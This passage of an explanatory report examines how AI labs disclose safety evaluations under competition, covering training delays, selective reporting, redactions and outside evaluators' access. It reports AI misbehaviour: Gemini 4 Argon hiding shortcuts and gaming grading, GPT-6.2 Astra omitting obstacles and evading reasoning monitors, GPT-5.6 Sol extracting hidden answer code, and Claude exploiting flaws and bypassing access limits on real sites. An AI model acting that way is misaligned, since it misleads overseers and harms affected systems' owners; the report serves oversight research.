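Anthropic followed in November, when it delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from that month to January. Amodei wrote that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in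 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had also paused some launches and would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's record mixed, since the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

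The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue while pretraining waits (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If Anthropic followed the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low.

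A delay's effect on evaluations differs from its effect on AI progress, however. Postponing pretraining doesn't lengthen the time between the end of training and a launch, when testers do most of their work. It could help indirectly if Anthropic used the six weeks to build better tests. The 14-day wait gives staff time to examine a new model before relying on it for research, but the rule as Amodei describes it doesn't require Anthropic to publish what they find. Holding back a finished model, as OpenAI did, gives testers the most extra time.

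The two companies also slowed down within a couple of months of each other. In the worked example of two labs deciding whether to test for another 30 days, waiting hurt a lab that did it alone but did little harm if both waited. The autumn delays were closer to both labs waiting, although there was no formal agreement and not every lab took part. Google DeepMind's index dates its card for Gemini 4 Argon to 13 October, about two weeks after OpenAI held back its own model.

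Holding a model back can reduce the safety information available to the public. OpenAI's list of recent documents includes the addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra but no system card for GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not meet the standard for release. Because labs write system cards for releases, the published record mainly covers models that passed.

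## Selective reporting and withheld findings

A report published on time can still mislead its readers. The lab can leave out a bad result, describe it flatteringly, or draw a conclusion that the results don't support. It can also withhold details because they are hazardous or secret. Competition could contribute to all four problems, but each could also have other causes.

| Problem | How competition could cause it | Other possible causes |
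|---|---|---|
| Results left out | Bad results put off customers | A test failed, ran late or seemed unimportant |
| Results framed favourably | Customers and investors read the summary | The writers simplified, or sincerely believed the model was safe |
| Conclusions without enough support | A finding of low risk lets the launch go ahead | Nobody knows which score would show real danger |
| Details withheld | Rivals could copy methods or see how fast the lab is progressing | The details could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system |

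Unpublished results are the hardest to study because outsiders seldom learn that they exist. The other problems are easier to find because readers can compare a summary with the findings below it, or a conclusion with the scores, and an outside evaluator can sometimes compare a public report with the private version.

### High scores and reassuring conclusions

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines the dangerous-capability evaluations that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by June 2025. Its main complaint is that the companies often reported high scores and concluded that the model wasn't too dangerous, without explaining how both could be true.

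OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Of the four biology tests it gave o3, the model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was reaching its ceiling, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 just below its threshold for dangerous capability rather than above it. OpenAI also said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges. Its deep research model had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would be sufficient.

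Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't yet help enough with the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended red teaming but published only the scores from six multiple-choice tests, so readers may not have seen the most important evidence. The model's hacking scores looked low enough to support DeepMind's conclusion about hacking, although DeepMind gave no threshold for either set of scores.

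Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Sonnet 4 did not. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. For one set of three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than an older model, Sonnet 3.7, which had already broken into two of them. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had warned that the biology benchmark LAB-Bench had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it said that the new models were below the threshold on this benchmark but didn't repeat the warning.

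Stein-Perlman also suspects that the labs' scores were too low because of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24. METR had earlier scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51, so changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anthropic said the two sets of scores weren't directly comparable. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, one score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's low scores weren't enough to show that.

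Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The 65% figure is more relevant for anyone who can try repeatedly and pick out the answer that works. Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic had planned to allow ten attempts, but by 2025 it was allowing one on such tasks.

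Stein-Perlman acknowledges that these examples of elicitation are cherry-picked, because the labs publish too little for a systematic study. Commercial motives also don't explain them very well. AI companies want to sell models that are good at software and research, so Anthropic had little reason to want a low score on RE-Bench. Google DeepMind corrected its own score upwards. Haste or lack of effort seems more likely than a plan to look harmless. Competition more plausibly explains the missing thresholds, since a published threshold could force a lab to delay a launch. Stein-Perlman thinks that labs could easily explain what would change their minds, but that better elicitation would take more work.

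### The same faults in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting a threshold and an expert average for its main virology test, but its November card still didn't show what result would have put the model over the higher CB-2 threshold.

Published conclusions also continued to go further than the evidence supported. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had become too capable for most of the relevant tests to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.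 Even if all 16 people had chosen it, they could have meant anything from 0% to 49%, which is too wide a range to support a claim of very low risk.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but apparently did not contact the participants who had given reassuring ones. It then wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement about that participant.

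METR (2026) also published its review of the uncorrected report, and agreed in both versions that the risk was very low. It based this view largely on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. A reader who had only Anthropic's evidence should have been less confident. METR (2026) was more positive about another Anthropic document from the same month, on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and found the evidence in it "generally clearly represented".

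Surveys had already caused problems in 2025. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk's criticism of the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Wijk, the model scored close to the ceiling on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research, and the median heavy user reported that it had doubled their productivity. Wijk thought that the self-reports were probably inflated, but that the card gave very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration. Anthropic seems to have turned to surveys because its models had become too capable for its tests to measure, which would have happened even without competitors.

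Two criticisms of the August 2026 risk report concern emphasis more than evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic essentially concedes several of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights an admission in the report's fourth section that, for eleven months until April 2026, filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not cover these chats. Anthropic had disclosed the gap, but many people who followed the news would have missed it because most of the press led with the company's higher rating for misalignment risk.

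Most of these examples come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes long risk arguments and lets METR check them. Critics would find far fewer such examples at a lab that did neither.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. One was its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had read the private version of the August report, so it could compare that version with what Anthropic told the public.

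Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

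The number matters because Anthropic's safety framework sets an early warning threshold at a doubling. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, for Anthropic to cross it, its models' overall capabilities must be improving, or look set to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI, rather than something like faster growth in computing power. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

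The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but its framing was selective. Someone who read only that sentence would have thought the company was confident of being below two, when it privately considered a higher figure plausible.

Trade secrecy is a poor explanation for this, because a rival that knows the factor is large but below two learns almost nothing useful from hearing that it might be slightly above two. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid the attention from crossing its own threshold, or someone may have just shortened a complicated paragraph. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to disclose the possibility, since faster research might impress investors. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That is much less reassuring than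 the sentence from August, although the models had also improved in the meantime.

### What Anthropic cut from METR's assessment

The other document was METR's assessment of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

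The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
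| Index scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

These figures are consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling. METR also based its judgement on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The redactions covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

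Redaction removed more of the support for some conclusions than for others. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

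Outsiders have to fill these gaps with rough models. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. A model's capabilities depend on both training computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better methods need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about twelve times, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence. The redacted estimates of algorithmic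 progress might have let readers check part of this calculation.

Anthropic described its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He considered the material commercially sensitive because rivals could use it to speed up their own work. Anthropic may also have had a safety motive, because its chief executive wants the whole industry to slow down, but both motives depend on there being other developers.

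These redactions are the most direct link between competition and detail missing from the public record, because the company itself cited other developers as the reason for them. METR reported that explanation without endorsing it, and readers can't check whether it fits every redaction. METR could still say where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, so readers have its verdict but lack the means to check it.

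Other reviews by METR show that Anthropic doesn't always redact so much. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published 16 days earlier with no redactions, although Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed any part of it. A rival would learn less from an argument about misalignment than from data on research speed, so the contrast fits the commercial explanation. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Anthropic also redacted nothing from the spring review of its claims about automated research, which touched on the same sensitive subject but involved much less access. Labs with rivals may therefore redact more when outsiders have had more access.

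METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. There was therefore no finding to publish. Rivals and critics who suspect that safety gets too small a share might have learned something from the result.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Legislators could then read details that Anthropic wouldn't publish, which would at least partly separate the public's interest in the evidence from competitors' interest in it.

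### When danger helps to sell a model

A lab can gain by making a model look dangerous as well as by making it look safe, because dangerous capabilities are often useful. A security company may want to buy a model after reading that it is good at hacking, and an investor may see an alarming acceleration of research as a sign that the lab is ahead of its competitors.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations, saying it was so good at hacking that these organisations should first use it to secure their own software. Mike Masnick of Techdirt wrote that the restriction was either the greatest marketing hype ever or an appropriate level of caution, and more likely "somewhere in between". People in the industry had told him that the model was useful but "not magical".

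In June, Ho reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Ho distinguished finding a software flaw from exploiting it, or turning it into a working attack. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. Anthropic's warning had a real basis, but a reader who heard only of a leap in hacking ability could have expected more than the evidence showed.

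Palo Alto Networks, a security customer with early access to several models, was more enthusiastic. It described "a step-change in capability", The Decoder reported. The company said three weeks of analysis with the models matched a year of manual penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems. However, the models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Opus 4.7 as well as Mythos, so this doesn't show how much Mythos added. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against hackers, so it may benefit when customers are worried.

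Publicizing a model's dangers can hurt the developer's business. In June, the Trump administration imposed export controls on two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut down access to both. Masnick reports that the administration acted because Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told the government about a jailbreak. A company that called its models dangerous purely for publicity would have taken a considerable risk, though Anthropic may not have expected this response.

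Anthropic also withheld some of its evidence about Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's explanation that human researchers, not AI, were responsible for the gains it could identify. Anthropic considered its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence, but this was also the evidence it was least able to publish, because the details were "research-sensitive". Readers who worried that AI was already building better AI had to trust Anthropic's account or rely on reviewers who had seen more.

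Anthropic published a survey figure suggesting that Mythos had made its staff four times more productive, but explained too little about it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. It also suggested that Anthropic should say so if it didn't consider the survey meaningful. A fourfold gain would be excellent advertising and, if true, an important warning. Without knowing the survey question, neither customers nor safety researchers can tell how seriously to take the figure.

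Commercial pressure may therefore distort reporting on different capabilities in different ways. Labs have more reason to exaggerate their models' skill at coding, hacking and research, which customers pay for, than their skill at helping a novice make a virus. The August risk report doesn't fit this pattern, because its public wording made Anthropic's research progress sound slower than the private version did, even though fast research impresses investors.

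### Bad news that labs publish

All three of the biggest American labs published unflattering findings in the autumn of 2026, while competing fiercely. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts but did not necessarily take fewer, since the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon had, in rare cases, tried to game its grading during training.

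Google could probably have chosen not to publish the accident without anyone outside the company finding out. Publishing it did benefit Google, because the episode supports its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. But other labs could also use the finding to avoid the same mistake, so a company that cared only about beating them would have had a reason to withhold it.

OpenAI disclosed in its announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra that, in two tests, the new model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. It added that extra instructions in Codex, its coding product, substantially reduced the problem. In the system card, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings cast doubt on the card's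 reassuring results, so a lab that wanted its card to look as good as possible would have left them out.

Anthropic's example is more mixed. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on its own tools. Anthropic called the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in earlier incidents. It had already briefed the White House and notified the agencies, so the news might well have come out anyway.

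Anthropic also withheld the names of the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Neither reason has to do with competitors. Some details still became public. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that Claude had bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts in Georgia, which sounds like one of the cases in Anthropic's account.

The disclosures from that summer are stronger evidence that labs sometimes look for unfavourable findings about their own models. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic responded by searching its own records and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and encouraged other labs to run similar searches.

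All of this is inconsistent with the simplest argument against competition, which is that rival labs hide whatever makes them look bad. It doesn't show how much they hide, because outsiders can count only the bad results that labs publish or that someone else discovers. A lab might also disclose moderate problems to gain a reputation for honesty while keeping quiet about a severe one.

Even a lab that intends to disclose everything can miss something. Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set from tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and then found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first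 scan flagged, and found no others as serious. It might not have found the fourth incident, or known that its first report was incomplete, if it hadn't been preparing records for an outsider.

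## Outside evaluators: access, time and the right to publish

Anthropic's fourth incident shows that an outside evaluator can improve the record before publishing anything. But the lab decides what the evaluator may see and usually has some say over what the evaluator may publish. These terms have changed a good deal since 2023. METR doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, but it uses their models for free.

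| Arrangement | Models | Inside information | Time | Payment | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early pilots, from 2023 | Mostly early checkpoints | Little | Days or weeks before launch | None | Company approval for some reports |
| OpenAI's general terms, November 2025 | Early checkpoints, some with fewer safeguards | Selected test results, sometimes raw reasoning | Mostly before launch | Offered to all testers | OpenAI's written approval |
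| METR's report on four labs, May 2026 | Best internal models | Capabilities, internal use, monitoring | One-month window | None | No veto, but redaction and silent exit |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | Before general release | None | OpenAI's approval |
| METR inside Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal models and tools | Close to what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Ongoing | None | No veto, but some redaction |
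| Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models and checkpoints | Selected records and staff | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | None for Transluce | Redaction, plus limits on some subjects |

### Testing before launch

METR first tested unreleased models in early 2023, when it was still part of a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. It tested early versions of GPT-4, but it couldn't fine-tune them and never had access to the version that OpenAI released. METR has since tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees the labs and that it would warn the public about anything alarming.

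By late 2025, OpenAI was giving some testers much more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that biology and hacking specialists tested models both with and without safeguards. Several groups could also read a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which can show whether it is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI offers all its testers payment, either in money or in free use of its models, though some decline it. The payment never depends on the result.

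OpenAI described its review of testers' publications as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, but the contract excerpts it published give it broader powers. One excerpt requires testers to get written approval before publishing and doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. Anything a tester creates with an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so a tester who thought them too strict couldn't have told readers what they were. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the excerpts itself.

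Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on the date when the tester wants to publish. OpenAI therefore has the most control over publication before a launch, when a warning would be most useful, and somewhat less once the model is on sale.

OpenAI also stated in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. This partly answers the complaint that testers saw only outdated versions, but not the complaint that they had too little time, because a tester might have had the final candidate for only a few days.

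### A report that no company could veto

METR tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public details could appear in the public report, but none had the right to approve that report as a whole. Each received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

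METR assessed companies rather than a particular model, so no launch date limited the work. METR hopes to repeat the exercise periodically, and Greenblatt proposes something similar for the labs' own reports.

A company could still avoid an unwelcome verdict by leaving the project, which it could do silently and for any reason until it approved some private information for publication. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth began and dropped out. The economists' argument that buyers will distrust a silent company holds only if buyers know the company had a chance to disclose.

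Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without any note. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective.

METR was unusually open about why it had accepted such terms. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, and this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stands by its conclusions.

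Leaving out weak claims is good practice, and allowing silent exits may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part. The lack of comparisons is a larger loss, because customers and recruits need to know which lab is doing better if labs are to compete on safety, and METR was one of very few organisations that had inside access to all four.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

About a month later, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under the older kind of agreement. METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text. The access was good and included the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

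METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
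|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement, so in this case more access didn't produce a clear answer. METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and fell below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared.

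According to METR, OpenAI's review did not change the evaluation's conclusions or tone. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, though it called the evaluation an excellent step forward.

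METR also found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitors caught the model cheating and hiding what it had done, they would probably catch something worse. This reasoning fails if a later model is caught misbehaving less often, because it may be more honest or just better at evading the monitors. METR doesn't think an ordinary pre-launch test can tell which, because that takes deep access to a lab's internal systems.

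Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reaches a similar view with a different argument. It points out that the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so testers who saw only that checkpoint could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

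### Inside Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied mostly on documents. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February report, METR saw five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material was enough for METR to find errors in Anthropic's argument, but Anthropic had chosen what METR saw.

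On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the announcement, describes the terms in more detail. The team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it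 doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

As announced, these were the best terms any lab had offered METR. It is less clear how they work in practice, because METR's first major publications after the announcement seem to have followed different rules. METR's review of 5 November states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one announced in October. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, so the two sides may have agreed the terms for this work before the new policy existed. That would help to explain how Anthropic could cut from the accompanying assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

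Those cuts led Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, to ask Anthropic for the full text. White (2026), head of Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December for the same commercial reasons that Anthropic had given METR. White called the redactions a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, saying this reasoning added to concerns that labs put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, which would keep the evidence from competitors unless it leaked.

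Some people doubt that a trusted outsider is a good substitute for public evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for auditing in the usual sense. Labs don't make standard claims that an auditor can confirm or reject, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An evaluator's verdict therefore rests mostly on judgement, which other researchers can't improve on without seeing the evidence. Cotra works at METR, so she is arguing against relying too heavily on organisations like her own.

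### Inside OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access there too. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined subject:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice.
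- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests of traits such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training.

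Goodfire's work is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers Transluce's computing costs. OpenAI must approve each participating staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI can request redactions, but an unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

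Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about it. This is the most important restriction. OpenAI's most powerful models are unreleased, so the public will not see some of the most useful findings, though the board committee can. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.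 Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Conversations with staff matter because documents show only what someone thought to record. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

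The rule about confirmation has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. The rule about unlisted employees is harder to defend, because it would discourage people who want to raise a concern without the company knowing.

OpenAI's staff already had reason to be careful. On 9 October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared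 OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an evaluator. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to tell evaluators anything OpenAI hasn't cleared. An approved list could make such conversations safer for the people on it.

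The November agreements are still an improvement on OpenAI's terms of a year earlier. OpenAI no longer treats the conditions of the work as secret, and Apollo can explain publicly what it couldn't examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these "meta-transparency" rights as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

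### Anthropic's example or the White House Accord

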